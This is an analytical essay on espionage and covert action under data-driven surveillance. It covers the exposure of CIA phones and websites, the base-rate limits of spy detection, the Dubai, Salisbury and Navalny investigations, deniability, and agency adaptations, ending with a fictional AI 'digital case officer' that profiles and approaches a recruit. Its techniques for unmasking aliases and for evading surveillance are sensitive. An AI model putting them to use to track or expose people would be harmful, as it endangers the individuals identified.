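### Phones that stood out

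Ignatius reports that the CIA once gave prepaid phones to a network of spies in a Middle Eastern country and told them to switch the phones on only to send messages. The local security service exposed the network with an algorithm it had written to find rarely used phones. Ignatius attributes the account to one unnamed intelligence source, does not name the country, and dates the events to more than a decade before 2025.

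The story resembles events in Lebanon in 2011, though nobody has confirmed that they are the same case. An unnamed source told the Los Angeles Times that Lebanon's security service had isolated CIA sources by analyzing whom each phone called, for how long and from where. Software can search the records of hundreds of thousands of numbers for phones that were used near an embassy, used only once or used only for quick calls. According to an Associated Press report quoted by Gizmodo, American officials said that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, did the same with commercial software and then turned to ordinary detective work.

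American officials disputed parts of the Los Angeles Times account, including a claim that the CIA's station chief had ignored a warning about the phones. Current and former officials gave ABC News a different explanation, Good Morning America reports. They said that two double agents had infiltrated the network and that Hezbollah learned which restaurant CIA officers used for meetings. Both explanations could be true, since knowing the restaurant would have made the phone records much easier to interpret.

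### The CIA's covert websites

Until 2013 the CIA communicated with many of its sources through websites that looked like ordinary news and hobby pages. Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer, told Reuters (Schectman and Sharafedin, 2022) that the agency had given him a Persian-language soccer site. When he typed a password into its search bar, a hidden message window opened. Iranian officers arrested him at Tehran's airport in late 2010, and he spent nearly a decade in prison.

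Reuters asked two independent analysts to examine an archived copy of the site. They found that anyone could open the page's code and see the words "message" and "compose", and that the code labeled the search bar "password". Each source had their own site, to protect the others if one was caught. But the sites shared the same hidden software, and many had consecutive internet addresses because the CIA had bought hosting space in bulk. Iran could therefore use one exposed site to find the rest, then see who visited them.

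Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) reports that the Canadian research group started from a single site and used public archives to map 885 websites, apparently aimed at at least 36 countries. The group judged that a motivated amateur could probably have done the same while the sites were online. This method is record linkage applied to web pages, and Iran seems to have used a simple version of it. According to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018), a summary of reporting by Yahoo News, Iranian intelligence found one site and then searched Google for features that others shared.

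The harm to sources is less certain than the technical flaw. *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran* (Dorfman and McLaughlin, 2018) cites 11 unnamed former officials for the claim that the breach led to the deaths of over two dozen sources in China in 2011 and 2012. In 2017, The New York Times had reported at least a dozen killings, in a passage quoted in Ciro Santilli's *timeline of public disclosures*, and said that officials still disagreed about whether China had hacked the system or had a mole in the CIA.

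Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, came under suspicion. Former officials quoted in Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) doubted that he could have caused all the losses, because he would not have known the sources' identities. In Hosseini's case, Reuters concludes only that the website probably led to his capture.

### The base-rate problem

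Each of these searches was narrow. The cartel's hacker started with people at the embassy, Hezbollah looked for traitors in its own ranks, and Iran started from a website it had already found. Searching a whole population is much harder because spies are so rare.

Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 spies, and a detector flags 99 percent of spies and 0.1 percent of innocent people. Now suppose the same detector searches only 2,000 people, made up of embassy staff and their contacts, and all 100 spies are among them.

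| | Whole population | Embassy staff and contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Spies among them | 100 | 100 |
| Spies flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | about 2 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 1% | 98% |

The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are spies = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of spies in the group, h is the proportion of spies that the detector flags, and f is the proportion of innocent people it flags. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by h/f, which is 990 for this detector. In the whole population, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 against before a flag and still about 100 to 1 against after it. Among the embassy's staff and contacts, a flag changes the odds from 19 to 1 against to 52 to 1 in favor.

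These error rates are invented, since no public study has measured how well any software detects spies, and they are probably generous. To do as well with the whole population as with the embassy group, the detector would have to flag only about one innocent person in five million.

A service can make fewer false matches by accepting only the strongest ones, but then it misses most of its targets. Lermen and colleagues calculated what would happen in their Reddit experiment if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, which is ten times the rate of spies in the example. If the system were set to get 90 percent of its answers right, it would find only about 9 percent of the true matches.

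### Why cover matters more

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, illustrates the same problem with litter. Scores of people in every city drop paper cups on the ground each day, and occasionally one of them is a case officer whose cup is a dead drop with a memory card glued inside. Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell that cup from the others. He concludes that a security service can't investigate every piece of litter, but it can investigate every piece that a known or suspected intelligence officer drops.

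Finding spies by patterns in data thus depends heavily on already suspecting someone. Mulligan concludes that cover will become more important, that services will need more officers under non-official cover, and that leaks of officers' names will do more damage. Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold trainees' names to Moscow. Mulligan considers that loss manageable but thinks a similar leak in the age of AI could be catastrophic.

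Sources have even more to lose if cover fails. Most of them live under their own names and do real jobs, so checking their identity finds nothing false. Contact with someone the service is already watching can expose them. In the embassy example, a source who meets only an officer posing as a businessman would not be among the 2,000 people, so the detector would never examine them. The 98 percent figure depends on all the spies being in that small group.

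Mulligan expects software to treat everyone who passes close to a known officer as a possible partner in a brush pass, identify them by face and start watching them at once. Small mistakes would matter too. An officer might set a cup down gently to keep the card inside from falling out, which a litterer wouldn't do. Mulligan's article is about what services should do and makes few claims about what they already do.

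### When checking every alarm is cheap

The argument from false alarms assumes that a service cannot follow up every alarm. That was true when each one required a team of watchers and several cars, but AI agents may have changed it. At the rate Thees and colleagues measured, running an agent on all 10,100 flagged people would cost about $23,000. With 100 agents running at once, the work would take a little over a day.

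Whether this would find the spies depends on what the agents can learn. If the follow-up had the same error rates as the original detector, but its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would leave 98 spies and about 10 innocent people, a list that would be very useful to a security service. If the agents only reread the same records, they would tend to repeat the detector's mistakes, such as flagging a salesman who carries two phones, travels often and pays in cash.

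No published study shows how often an AI agent wrongly decides that someone is a spy. The nearest figure comes from Thees and colleagues, whose software gave a wrong name for one of the 16 volunteers who could not be identified from public information. That sample is tiny, and naming a phone's owner is a different task from identifying a spy. If a follow-up check were wrong that often, it would leave more than 600 innocent people on the list with the 98 spies.

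Some alarms can only be checked with evidence that no database contains. Mulligan suggests in a footnote that a service could pay people nearby a small fee to inspect a piece of litter or take a photograph. This would work for a few suspicious pieces of litter, but someone would have to reach each one before the source did, and everyone who received an offer, possibly including the spy, would learn what the service was looking for.

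Easier follow-up therefore weakens Mulligan's premise more than his conclusion. AI agents are good at testing a person's cover by checking whether a company has customers, whether a career left traces and whether a traveler's story fits the bookings. A service could now run these checks on anyone who triggers an alarm, including people it had no earlier reason to suspect. An officer with a thin story would be more likely to fail, but the agents would find little on one who really does sell pumps.

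The rarity of spies also protects them less in a state that doesn't mind harming innocent people. The 10,100 people in the example are about one in every thousand inhabitants. A government could bar all of them from sensitive jobs and foreign travel without learning which 99 were spies.

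## Covert operations and deniability

A covert operation is easier to trace than quiet espionage, at least after it has happened. Investigators of a killing or a bombing know the place and the time, so they can search the records for whoever was there. Security services struggle to find a spy among millions of people because they don't know where to start.

Exposure can end an operation's secrecy, its operatives' anonymity and its sponsor's deniability, and a state can lose one of these without losing the others. Clandestine espionage needs secrecy above all, because a stolen document loses much of its value once its owner knows about the theft. A covert operation can often do without secrecy, because the sponsor wants to hide only its own role. Plausible deniability is a state's ability to deny that role when no one can show that it is lying.

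### The Dubai killing, 2010

Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, who arranged weapons shipments from Iran for Hamas, landed in Dubai under a false name on January 19, 2010, and was dead in his hotel room less than six hours later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dubai assassination spotlights top cop skills in a modern-day Casablanca*, the killers injected him with a muscle relaxant and suffocated him, and hotel staff found the door latched from the inside. Hamas first announced that he had died of cancer. The killers apparently wanted to conceal that there had been an operation at all, but forensic tests showed that he had been killed.

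Dubai's police had three useful sets of records, of which travel records were the most important. Spyscape's popular account, *The Dubai Operation*, describes how police looked for people who had been in Dubai on the dates of al-Mabhouh's trips, then compared the names with hotel guest lists. This worked because the team had visited repeatedly. *The Anatomy of Mossad's Dubai Operation*, a Der Spiegel reconstruction, dates earlier visits to February, March and June 2009. Zetter (2011), in *Dubai Assassination Followed Failed Attempt by Same Team*, relays a report that the same people tried to poison al-Mabhouh that November.

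Camera footage showed two suspects in tennis clothes riding up in the elevator with al-Mabhouh, and one of them following him along the corridor to see his room number. A colleague then booked the room opposite. Schneier (2010), in *The Mahmoud al-Mabhouh Assassination*, reports that the police spent about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person, on footage from some 1,500 cameras, with the help of face recognition software.

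Phone and payment records tied the suspects together. They never called one another directly but called numbers in Austria. The National's *The movements of the Dubai hit team suspects* reports that police took these numbers to be a command center. Several suspects also paid with a brand of card that few people in Dubai used. Both habits gave the police something to search for, as rarely used phones did in Lebanon.

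Less than four weeks after the killing, the police chief published the names, photographs and passport details of 11 suspects, and the list later grew to about 30. The police had the suspects' faces and aliases but not their real names, although CSIS counts this as identifying the Mossad operatives. The published names belonged to other people, who had been at home that night. At least ten of those people were Israelis with a second citizenship, which pointed toward Israel.

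By October 2010 the police had not found any of the suspects. According to The National's *Mabhouh, Mossad and the jackal who vanished into thin air*, one Israeli, Uri Brodsky, was arrested over the killing, got bail in Germany and flew home. Israel's ambassador in London said he was unable to shed any light on the matter. The operation was no longer secret, and the operatives could hardly work abroad again now that their faces were known, but Israel never had to admit anything.

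### The Salisbury poisoning, 2018

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia on a bench in Salisbury, England. A Novichok nerve agent had poisoned them. British police used camera footage and travel records to single out two men who had flown in from Moscow. In September they published the men's pictures and the names in their passports, Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov.

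The police did not publish the men's real names, but Bellingcat and its Russian partner, The Insider, found them. They obtained the Russian passport file for "Petrov", which contained no history before 2009 and was stamped with an instruction not to give out information. Guessing that the men were military officers, they searched records and photographs from military academies and found Colonel Anatoliy Chepiga, whom they identified as "Boshirov" from an old passport photograph. They later identified "Petrov" as Alexander Mishkin, a military doctor. Hanley (2026), in *The Battlefield Is Everywhere*, places both men in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

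Hanley, a former CIA officer, credits the success partly to automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram, which for about ten euros returned Chepiga's passport number, license plate, traffic violations and usual parking places. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) describes that lookup, which starts from Chepiga's full name, as a demonstration. It could add detail once the researchers knew who he was, but it could not have identified him from his alias.

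Phone records linked the two men to the organization behind them. According to Hanley, the head of a military medical institute in St. Petersburg communicated with the commander of Unit 29155 at least 65 times between November 2017 and early March 2018.

### The Navalny poisoning, 2020

Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on August 20, 2020. Bellingcat was already studying the phone records of a Russian research center that it linked to nerve agents, and it had noticed a burst of calls in early July between the center's executives and FSB officers. The calls gave Bellingcat reason to suspect the FSB, and it next tried to identify the individuals involved.

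The researchers guessed that anyone trailing Navalny would avoid his flights and travel slightly earlier. They searched passenger lists for people who had flown to Novosibirsk on the same day as Navalny or the day before, and who also held tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for August 20 or 21. One man, Aleksey Frolov, matched closely and had never boarded his return flight. His ticket had been booked together with those of two other men, Ivan Spiridonov and Vladimir Panyaev.

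Frolov and Spiridonov had flown around Russia for years but had no taxpayer number, car or registered address. Panyaev was using his real name. An app that collects people's phone contacts showed that somebody had saved his number under "FSB Vladimir Alexandrovich Panyaev". His past flights matched several of Navalny's trips, and on one of them he traveled with a man called Aleksey Alexandrov.

Alexandrov and Frolov had the same first name and the same birthday, one year apart, and Alexandrov's wife's maiden name was Frolova. Alexandrov's phone connected to a mast near Navalny's hotel in Novosibirsk on August 14, and just after midnight on August 20 it was near Navalny's hotel in Tomsk. Alexandrov had bought no tickets for that trip, but Frolov had, so Bellingcat concluded that the two were the same man.

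Alexandrov's calls led to the rest of the group. One contact had registered his car at the address of an FSB special operations center, as had 190 other people. Another, Stanislav Makshakov, had paid for hundreds of parking sessions in Moscow, and his car's papers gave the address of a military research center that had worked on chemical weapons. Bellingcat believes he supervised the operation.

### Bought data and automation

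Police in Dubai and Britain could legally collect most of the records they needed. Bellingcat instead used a black market where low-level employees of banks, phone companies and police departments sell records. It says a few hundred euros buys months of an intelligence officer's phone data. Investigators who use AI still depend on getting such records, because software can only search what somebody has already obtained.

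| Step | Where investigators got the data | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching travelers to the target's trips (Dubai, Navalny) | Police used border and hotel records; Bellingcat bought passenger lists | Little, since ordinary database software can do it |
| Following people through camera footage (Dubai, Salisbury) | Police collected it | Face recognition replaces most of the viewing |
| Linking phones through their calls (all three cases) | Police used phone records; Bellingcat bought them | AI agents can choose which contact to follow next |
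| Finding the person behind an alias (Salisbury, Navalny) | Bought or leaked files, social media | Face search and AI agents can compare many candidates |
| Connecting that person to a service (Salisbury, Navalny) | Leaked vehicle registers, a contacts app, public maps | AI agents can check addresses and employers in bulk |

The search for a face was already partly automatic in 2020. Hanley describes a face recognition service that matched one FSB officer's cover identity to a photograph his wife had posted online. Automating video review would save the most work. Dubai's police could get through a day of footage from their 1,500 cameras in a day by running one copy of a program per camera, even if each copy worked only as fast as the camera had filmed. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of any of these investigations with current software, so the actual saving is a guess.

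The guesses that moved the cases forward are harder to automate. Bellingcat got its list of names by guessing that the pursuers would take earlier flights. A capable AI agent might well make the same guess or simply test every possibility, but it would also produce many false leads for someone to check.

### From traces to states

The argument that data will end covert action has four steps. First, phones, cameras and payments leave records that somebody keeps. Second, those records identify the operatives. Third, the operatives' identities reveal the state that sent them. Fourth, a state that expects exposure will give up such operations.

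Traces of covert operations survive more often than they used to, but it matters who holds them. In Deutsche Welle's interview *Bellingcat on Navalny*, lead researcher Christo Grozev suggested that nobody had deleted the FSB team's records because the group was so secret that it probably could not tell the colleagues who would have done the deleting. He doubted that the method would keep working after publication. A state can clean up its own registers but cannot change copies that have already leaked, so Bellingcat checks new databases against old leaked ones.

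Tradecraft mistakes largely determine whether traces identify the operatives. The FSB usually made an alias by keeping the officer's first name and birthday, moving the birth year by one and using the surname of his wife or girlfriend. Choosing names at random would have removed that clue, although the flights and phone locations would still have matched. Dubai's police had far more footage than Bellingcat but never identified the people behind the aliases. They could not ask Israel for its records, and the records were not for sale.

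Identifying an operative implicates a state only if investigators can show that the operative works for it. That was easy with intelligence officers who had registered their cars at their agency's address. It is harder with criminals hired online, whom Russia now uses widely. But people often blame a state without knowing who the operatives were, as they did after the 2010 assassination of Mahmoud al-Mabhouh in Dubai, because few others had the motive and the skill.

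Using a mathematical model, Joseph and Malis (2025) find in *Cover Stories* that a government can protect its deniability by taking a weak public action alongside a covert one, so that observers can credit the public action with the result. Their main example is the CIA's role in overthrowing Guatemala's government in 1954. Better surveillance alone does not expose this tactic, which works by explaining away circumstantial evidence. But the cover story is of little use if investigators can name the operatives.

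### Implausible deniability

The argument also assumes that a covert operation fails once people know who did it. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) disputes this on historical grounds. American policy from 1948 required that outsiders see no sign of government responsibility, and that the government could plausibly deny it if they did. Yet newspapers reported on the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and in the 1980s President Reagan openly hinted at American aid to the Afghan resistance.

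Cormac and Aldrich distinguish whether a state's role is apparent from whether the state acknowledges it. A state has plausible deniability when its role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. Many operations that governments counted as successes were apparent but unacknowledged, which Cormac and Aldrich call implausible deniability. British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's involvement and "deniable" if there was some evidence but ministers could still deny it in Parliament. Data of the kind that exposed Chepiga can make an untraceable operation apparent, but the government responsible can still refuse to acknowledge it.

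States sometimes want their rivals to know about their covert operations. In the 1960s Britain fought a secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and Egypt's president knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6 was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have eased the pressure on Moscow. But rivals do not always get the message, and British raids against Indonesia had less effect than intended because Indonesian units passed on so little of what had happened to them.

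Rivals may also keep each other's secrets because both want to limit the fight, a practice called "tacit collusion." Cormac and Aldrich draw on the political scientist Austin Carson's study of the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Washington knew but said nothing, because making it public would have created pressure to retaliate against the Soviet Union itself. Something similar happened in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and neither government treated it as a clash between the two countries.

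Independent investigators are not part of such arrangements. A government that learns of an operation from its own counterintelligence service can stay silent, but if a journalist publishes the operatives' names, it has to explain to voters why it is doing nothing. Publication should therefore make tacit collusion harder, but the Syrian case suggests that collusion is still possible. Newspapers reported the deaths at the time, but as long as neither government confirmed the story, both could avoid responding.

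Implausible deniability also has drawbacks. Cormac and Aldrich warn that once everyone expects covert action, rumors of it spread about events that no intelligence service was involved in, and a sponsor loses control of the message it meant to send.

### Does exposure deter?

In *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, Joseph and Poznansky (2018) offer the best evidence that communications technology discourages covert action. They studied declassified American interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War, both military operations and election meddling. Leaders were much less likely to choose a covert option when the target country had dense communications networks, which make exposure more likely. The result held for five measures of those networks. They suggest that Cold War-style operations "may well be a thing of the past".

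The finding covers only one democracy, the United States, and is based on operations it has since declassified. It also compares covert action with the alternatives. A president who fears exposure may use open force instead, so fewer covert operations need not mean fewer interventions. The finding concerns how leaders act when they expect to be caught, so it is relevant only to leaders who want to avoid exposure.

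Exposed intelligence operations often do little harm to relations between the countries involved. *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020* (Taylor, 2025) examined 174 exposed operations and found that only 26 did more than minor damage and none did catastrophic damage. Over 98 percent of human espionage cases had minor or negligible consequences, but only about a third of covert action or interference cases did. Taylor rates the damage from the Salisbury attack as critical, the most serious level any case reached, and the damage from the Dubai killing one level lower.

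Taylor also links denial to serious consequences. The accused state had denied involvement in 68 percent of the cases with serious consequences and in 41 percent of the others. Denial may not have caused the difference, because governments are most likely to deny the violent operations that would have caused outrage anyway. Taylor acknowledges that the sample is also biased because it contains only cases that became public, while governments settle many others privately. Outside investigators take away the option of settling quietly, so the average consequences of exposure could become more serious as their methods spread.

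Russia's record shows that the diplomatic damage from exposure may matter little to a determined state. Taylor rates the damage to relations with Britain from the 2006 killing of Alexander Litvinenko in London as serious, yet the Salisbury attack followed 12 years later. Western governments then expelled scores of Russian officials, and within two and a half years the FSB team had poisoned Navalny. Exposure did not protect him either. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Kremlin hit squad targeting Putin's opponents exposed by FBI, investigation shows*, five European governments said in February 2026 that Russia had probably killed him in 2024 with a toxin found in dart frogs. He was in a Russian prison when he died, so no operative had to board a plane or cross a border to reach him.

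Exposure seems to have damaged the units responsible. Hanley writes that Russia's General Staff created a new unit, Center 795, in December 2022 because the Salisbury investigation had done so much harm to Unit 29155. Meduza's *Russia created an elite hit squad to target its opponents abroad* (2026) quotes The Insider's judgment that the new unit was built for killings and abductions under "a veil of corporate deniability". In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) goes further, arguing that the loss of secrecy has opened new ways for Russia to act against NATO countries without starting a war. The evidence since 2018 fits a narrower conclusion, that exposure makes Russia reorganize and makes each operation harder but has not persuaded the government to stop.

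### Operations that stayed hidden until they struck

Three large covert operations have recently succeeded despite constant surveillance. In September 2024, more than 3,000 pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded at almost the same moment, by CSIS's count, and hundreds of hand-held radios also exploded. Hezbollah had bought the devices and handed them out to its own people. Grey Dynamics' *Covert Action Today* attributes both attacks to Mossad, which had tampered with the devices in the supply chain.

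On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones hidden in trucks, an operation known as Spiderweb. Ukraine said it had spent about 18 months preparing it. Twelve days later, Israel began a war against Iran, and Mossad operatives attacked Iranian air defenses with drones and missiles they had smuggled into the country.

All three operations took long preparation but needed secrecy only until the attack. Once the drones had flown, it no longer mattered whether investigators could trace the trucks. The sponsors also had no need to deny responsibility afterward. Ukraine claimed its attack the same day, Mossad released video of its own operation, and Israel's prime minister acknowledged the pager attack about two months later. Taylor notes that relations between open enemies have little room to get worse, and each state was already fighting its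 target or about to.

Recent covert operations also rely more on objects than on people to reach the target. Cameras recorded al-Mabhouh's killers because they had to follow him to his door. An altered pager or a truck carrying hidden weapons appears in records as ordinary trade, and nobody has a reason to single it out among millions of other shipments. As with spies, these operations probably left traces, but the traces would have helped only someone who already suspected a particular company or truck.

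The three cases show that a long, complicated covert operation can still get past Russia, Iran and Hezbollah, all of which were looking hard for spies. They do not show how often such operations succeed. Operations that a security service stops early often stay unknown, because neither side wants to talk about them. Much of what the public knows about the drone attacks also comes from their sponsors, who had reasons to make their work look clever.

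None of them tests whether a state can still hide its role for years after a killing, but the best-documented case of 2026 suggests that this is difficult. On February 24, Colombian authorities arrested Denis Alimov, an officer of Center 795, at Bogotá's airport at the request of American prosecutors, who accuse him of plotting against two Chechen dissidents in Europe and offering $1.5 million for each. Alimov spoke only Russian and Darko Durovic, the man he had hired, spoke only Serbo-Croatian, so they ran their encrypted messages through Google Translate, according to Hanley. The FBI got a court order and read the translations.

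Alimov had also used his operational phone number to join public fitness groups on Telegram, which helped investigators map the network. Durovic had been in custody since about March 2025, nearly a year before Alimov flew to Colombia. The charges are allegations (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), but The Insider's *Lost in translation*, published within weeks of the arrest, identified the unit's leaders, sponsors and location.

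## How intelligence services have adapted

Russia responded to the exposure of Unit 29155 by building another unit. Other services have changed how their officers live, where they meet sources and what they let software do. They rarely explain these changes in public, so the evidence comes mostly from arrests, official speeches and former officers. Arrests show methods that failed, speeches include only what a service is willing to let rivals know, and former officers' knowledge goes out of date.

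### True names and lived cover

An alias fails when a border database connects it to another name. An officer can avoid this by traveling under their true name and lying only about the reason for the trip, because their fingerprints, graduation photograph and old conference programs will all match the passport.

SCSP considers even the cautious rule of one alias per country obsolete, because face recognition can link an officer using an alias to old photographs online. The number of officers who have switched to their true names is not public. The main drawback of using a true name is that an exposed officer has no other identity to fall back on, and the exposure also affects relatives, former classmates and every company that employed the officer.

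Non-official cover has also become harder to build. According to a David Ignatius column republished by Station HYPO, the CIA's default answer to tradecraft problems for decades was to rely more on officers posing as bankers or business consultants. Those officers could once take a cover job with little preparation, but now they need an authentic online history without gaps, which someone has to start years in advance. By Mulligan's argument, services increasingly need this kind of cover.

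Russia has long sent intelligence officers abroad to live under false identities. Sergey Cherkasov, whom Dutch and American authorities identified as a GRU officer, lived for about a decade as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira and earned a master's degree under that name. In April 2022 the Netherlands turned him away when he arrived for an internship at the International Criminal Court, and Brazil jailed him for using false documents. Brazilian police then searched national records for other people who had a genuine birth certificate but almost no trace of a childhood. They found at least nine Russian officers.

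Years of work had given each officer a convincing adult life, but the same gap in their early lives let the police find one after another, much as shared software had exposed the CIA's covert websites. An officer with a true name and a real career has no such gap. A service can also recruit people who already work in shipping or engineering, but few of them will want intelligence work, and those who do must still do their ordinary jobs all week.

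### Meetings in third countries

A source who meets an officer in the source's own country risks being filmed by cameras that the local security service controls. If they meet in another country, the footage and hotel records are held by a government that may have no interest in either person. According to Reuters, Gholamreza Hosseini, the Iranian engineer with the soccer website, was about to fly to Bangkok to meet CIA officers when he was arrested in Tehran.

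However, the trip itself creates a record. After General Asgari disappeared, Iran reviewed its citizens' foreign travel, and a source with no good reason to visit Thailand twice a year would have stood out. Many officials with access to secrets need permission to go abroad. Those who can travel may manage only a few meetings a year, which gives an officer little chance to notice that a source is frightened, lying or under another service's control.

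### Recruiting online

Online contact spares intelligence agencies and potential sources from travelling, at least at the start. The CIA publishes recruitment videos in the languages of the countries it wants sources from. CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* describes a Mandarin film about a fictional mid-level officer who watches political loyalists replace qualified colleagues and decides to contact the agency. GPS Daily's *Beijing vows measures after CIA Chinese language recruitment ad* (2026) reports the Chinese government's response.

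In September 2025 the British service MI6 opened Silent Courier, a portal where volunteers can offer information. It is on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. The CIA's old websites depended on looking like soccer or hobby pages, so anyone who saw through the disguise could find the sources behind them. MI6 advertises its portal openly and relies on the software to make visitors hard to identify among its other users.

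A public invitation also reaches fabricators and hostile services. A security service can send in false volunteers or build a copy of the portal and wait for its own citizens to use it. Neither the CIA nor MI6 has said publicly how many useful sources it has gained through public invitations.

Intelligence services can also use fake employers to find recruits. On June 10, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 internet domains belonging to sham consulting companies. According to the FBI's affidavit, the operators began creating the sites in November 2023. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on hiring platforms and looked for current and former government and military employees, including people with security clearances.

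The scheme compressed the stages of a classic recruitment into what resembled ordinary freelance work. The job posting helped officers spot candidates, since applicants volunteered their own experience. The supposed client paid them well for research reports, then pressed for "exclusive" or "insider" information. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the arrangement look normal. The operators used invented people, stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and paid through cryptocurrency and payment accounts in fictitious names. An applicant could pass on secrets without learning that the client was an intelligence service, and no officer had to travel abroad.

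American officials attribute the sites to Chinese intelligence, though the Justice Department used the word "suspected" in its headline, and the operators have denied any foreign government involvement. *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the seizures among American accusations made without solid evidence. A week before the seizures, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using the same approach. *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, also describes the sites as part of a broader effort on professional networking platforms.

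Every approach creates a possible witness. Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, reports that the FBI learned of the sites from people who came forward because something, such as payment in cryptocurrency, seemed odd. Suppose that each person approached has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

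1 − 0.99^n

Approaching 10 people carries about a 10 percent chance of exposure, and approaching 300 carries about a 95 percent chance. A careful officer who approaches a few people may well go unnoticed, but a service running a campaign on hiring platforms should expect exposure and plan to replace its websites. The FBI believes that other sites are still operating.

### Amateurs hired through messaging apps

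Since the expulsions that followed the Salisbury poisoning, Russia has relied more on people who already live in the target country, often recruiting them through Telegram. These recruits don't need false passports, and the person paying them can stay in Russia.

In March 2024 men hired by Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old Briton, set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Earl had been in contact with the Russian mercenary group Wagner through Telegram. His contact afterward complained that he had acted without approval and so could not be paid. In October 2025 a British court jailed Earl for 17 years and five other men for shorter terms over the fire and related plots.

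Such failures are common. Polish officials said in October 2025 that they had detained 55 people suspected of working for Russian intelligence. Amateurs film themselves, keep their messages and recruit unreliable friends. The sponsor cannot supervise them closely without leaving the kind of trail it hired them to avoid, as Alimov did with his translated messages.

The method remains useful to Russia despite arrests. CSIS counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though such counts depend on what investigators can attribute and omit plots that nobody noticed. When an arson fails, Russia loses little money and no trained officers, and an arrested amateur may know only a username. A service can therefore tolerate a higher failure rate than it could if it used its own staff.

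Hired amateurs can do operatives' work such as starting fires and watching railway lines, but they are far worse substitutes for sources because they lack a security clearance or a cabinet secretary's trust.

### Blending into ordinary data

The CIA's rarely used phones in the Middle East failed because their lack of activity drew attention. Aaron Brown, a former CIA case officer, told Ignatius: "The more you try to hide, the more you stand out."

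An officer can instead leave a normal amount of data that supports the cover story. Companies now sell tools for part of this. Cape, an American mobile network founded in 2022, rotates phone identifiers among thousands of customers, which makes any one of them harder to follow. It has customers in and out of government, but that does not show that case officers use it in the field.

Hiding in a crowd also works only for people who resemble the rest of it. In 2016 the data scientist Mike Yeagley bought advertising data from phones in Syria. He found devices that had spent time near Fort Bragg, the home of American special operations forces, and later appeared at an abandoned cement plant in the Syrian desert. The plant was the secret headquarters of a task force fighting the Islamic State. The phones stood out there, though they would have drawn no attention in a North Carolina supermarket.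 The military quickly tightened its phone security after Yeagley told it about them.

Blending in is also tiring, since the officer has to keep up an ordinary life every day, and each additional record might contradict another.

### Contact without electronics

Dead drops and brief meetings remove another weakness by avoiding electronic messages. Mulligan points out that a properly executed dead drop moves information securely and gives the officer confidence that it came from the source. AI threatens both the security of electronic messages and confidence in who sent them. Deepfakes make a familiar voice or face on a screen less trustworthy, and AI may help attackers get around encryption through better phishing or by finding mistakes in the software that implements it.

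Mulligan describes modern communications as an addition to the old techniques, which services never abandoned, but he left the CIA in 2014 and gives no figures on current use.

The old techniques expose officers and sources to cameras again. An officer cannot safely use a meeting place that is on film, and Glenn Chafetz's example of a dead drop filmed twice, a week apart, applies to any hiding place near a camera. A drop is also slow, and a source in trouble may need an answer the same night. Services therefore have to choose between electronic contact, which a rival may intercept or trace, and physical contact, which a rival may film.

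AI could help officers choose places to meet, much as businesses already use it to choose sites for new shops. Mulligan warns that a security service could run the same software to predict an officer's choice. He wants officers to keep using their own idiosyncratic judgment. This is a sensible precaution, although people who believe they are choosing at random also tend to fall into habits.

### The digital case officer

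Most ideas for using AI with human sources are still proposals. The most detailed is the digital case officer, which SCSP developed in 2025 through workshops with intelligence officials, former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry. SCSP used only unclassified material and looked one to three years ahead.

The proposal opens with a language model's fictional account of a day in 2028. Software called MARA searches public, commercial and classified data and picks out a researcher, code-named ALMOND, at another country's research and development ministry. Anonymous posts questioning the ethics of national research policy, travel records and signs of social withdrawal suggest that ALMOND may be open to an approach. MARA scores the researcher's suitability, access and motivation. With a case officer's permission, it then starts a conversation on a technical message board under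 an invented identity.

After about a week, ALMOND suggests a secure way to keep talking, and the human officer takes over. The officer, posing as a corporate recruiter, meets ALMOND in person. MARA prompts the officer through a wearable device and drafts the meeting report. Later that day, it detects that ALMOND's device has briefly connected to a suspicious network and recommends waiting.

The software could save case officers time as well as dangerous travel. An officer can keep up only so many conversations, most of which lead nowhere, while the software could run hundreds and remember every detail. But a week of messages creates a written record on a system the officer does not control, and the risk of exposure grows with each additional approach. A rival service could also invent malcontents to attract the software and learn what it looks for. In the story, MARA detects signs that a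 hostile AI may be manipulating ALMOND's online presence.

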